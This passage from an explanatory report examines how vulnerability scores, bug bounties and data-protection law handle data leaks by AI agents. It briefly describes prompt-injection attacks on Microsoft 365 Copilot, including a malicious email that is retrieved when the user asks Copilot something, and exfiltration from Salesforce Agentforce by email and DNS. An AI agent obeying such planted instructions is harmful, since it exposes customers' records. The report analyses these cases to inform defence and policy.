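These results match Microsoft's scores for ShareLeak and SearchLeak. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave SearchLeak a score of 6.5, citing the required user interaction, while Varonis, which found the flaw, called it critical. Requiring one click thus lowers the severity from "high" to "medium". However, an article reposted on SoylentNews as *SearchLeak exploit shows why the industry's approach to LLM security fails* says that Microsoft itself rated the flaw critical. Both reports can be right, because Microsoft publishes its own severity rating alongside the CVSS score.

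Careful assessors could fill in the user interaction field differently for the same attack on an agent. *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, December 2026) describes attacks in which a malicious email stays in the inbox until the user asks Copilot for something and Copilot retrieves it. The attacks are called "zero-click" because the victim never opens the email, but they still depend on the victim making a request.

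The calculation has no field for more important features, such as the attack's success rate, so an instruction that works every time could score the same as one that works once in fifty. Leaking a handful of serious records and leaking an entire customer database can both count as a high loss of confidentiality. The score is also assigned to the product, although the damage depends on what each deployer has connected to it.

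Scores can therefore be too low as well as too high. *SkillVetBench* (2026), a study of the reusable skills that agents load, found that skills with data-exposure problems averaged only 1.84 under CVSS 4.0, although a language model acting as judge marked them suspicious. The paper says the scores are low because static scoring can't represent a leak caused by a skill's instructions. The judge could be mistaken, so this disagreement doesn't prove which method is right.

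OWASP is developing a replacement for CVSS for AI systems. According to AI Era, version 0.8 of the *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, from March 2026, starts from the CVSS score and adds factors such as how independently the agent acts and how much its tools can do. That should describe an agent better, but a vendor can't publish a single score for all its customers, because the shop's agent and the clinic's agent would get different ones. Each deployer would have to score its own agent, which many small businesses are unlikely to manage.

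### Paying for each bypass

Bug bounties also treat a leak as a defect that can be fixed once and closed. Anthropic paid Elad Meged for each round of attacks on its pipeline. He told Help Net Security that this "bounty-per-bypass" model sends a perverse signal, because each payment suggests that the company has closed the matter when the underlying exposure remains. Each patch also showed him where the boundary had moved, and therefore where to look next. He preferred Google's description of its fix as an update to the trust model, which at least identifies the problem as structural.

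Other products show the same pattern. After Salesforce restricted the web addresses Agentforce could contact, Capsule got data out by email. In September 2026, Poireault's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* reported more weaknesses, called SalesBleed, that let CRM data out through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. Microsoft patched SearchLeak in June and then the three ReLeak attacks between September 17 and November 15.

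Still, Meged says that paying was the right decision and that each fix closed a real hole. Each fix stops everyone who would have copied the published attack, and they outnumber the people able to invent the next one. Cato knew of no real attacks through ReLeak before Microsoft closed the routes. But Meged found that his attacks became harder to detect with every round, so patching may leave a company with fewer attackers who are harder to detect.

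The argument is about what a vendor does after it has paid for a report. Structural repairs are more expensive and can break customers' workflows, as Google's did. A vendor that isn't ready to cause that disruption could keep paying for reports of individual bypasses and still tell customers which exposure remains. Customers who are told only that the problem is "fixed" have no reason to narrow the agent's credentials.

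### Legal duties after a leak

Legal responsibility for a leak depends little on whether the model, the platform or a setting caused it. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places the main duties on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The shop is the controller of its order records. A vendor that handles those records on the shop's behalf is normally a *processor*, which has fewer duties.

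The controller and the processor must both provide security appropriate to the risk, given the state of the art and the cost. The controller must also design its systems to protect data and, by default, to use only the personal data each purpose requires. Letting a shop's support agent read every customer's orders to answer a question about one parcel is hard to reconcile with that duty. As the controller, the shop must choose processors that offer sufficient guarantees, so blaming the vendor's setup is a weak defence.

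The duty of data protection by design and by default binds the controller but doesn't directly bind the company that wrote the software, so a shop can be answerable for a default that its vendor chose. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is due to require software makers to provide secure default settings from December 2027, but it largely leaves out services that run only in the cloud, as many agent platforms do.

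A personal data breach under the GDPR includes accidental disclosure, so a leak counts even without an attacker. A processor must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay. The controller must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to the people affected is high, the controller must tell them too. Someone harmed can claim full compensation from any controller or processor that bears some responsibility, without waiting for the companies to settle who was at fault. The company that pays can then recover a share from the others.

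These rules protect people, not trade secrets, so they did not cover the plans for unreleased features in the screenshots Glow found. They also did not cover the "unrelated business information" that Sage Copilot disclosed, if that information concerned only companies.

Every US state has a breach notification law, but many of these laws apply only if a leak includes a name together with something like a social security number, a bank account number or a password. A leak of Ben's address and order history might not qualify. A company that holds data for another business must generally report a breach to that business, which then tells the people affected. Maine gives a company 30 days to notify people once it knows of a breach and its scope. The Maine Attorney General's entry on the Instagram takeovers lists June 19, 2026 as the date Meta notified consumers, 19 days after it discovered the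 takeovers, but has no field for which component failed.

All these deadlines start only when somebody notices the leak, which took more than six weeks in Meta's case. Demonstrations that use invented records don't require notification, which is one reason so few of the recorded cases appear in public filings.

Guidance such as the document CISA and its four counterparts issued in May 2026 is advice and can't settle who is liable. Coverage of the recorded cases mentions no fine or court judgment that divides responsibility among a developer, a vendor and a deployer. The nearest well-known ruling, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), concerned bad advice rather than a leak. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible after its website chatbot misinformed a customer about refunds, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A shop that blamed its agent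 for reading out Ben's address would probably also be held responsible, but the tribunal did not have to decide what the airline's suppliers owed the airline.
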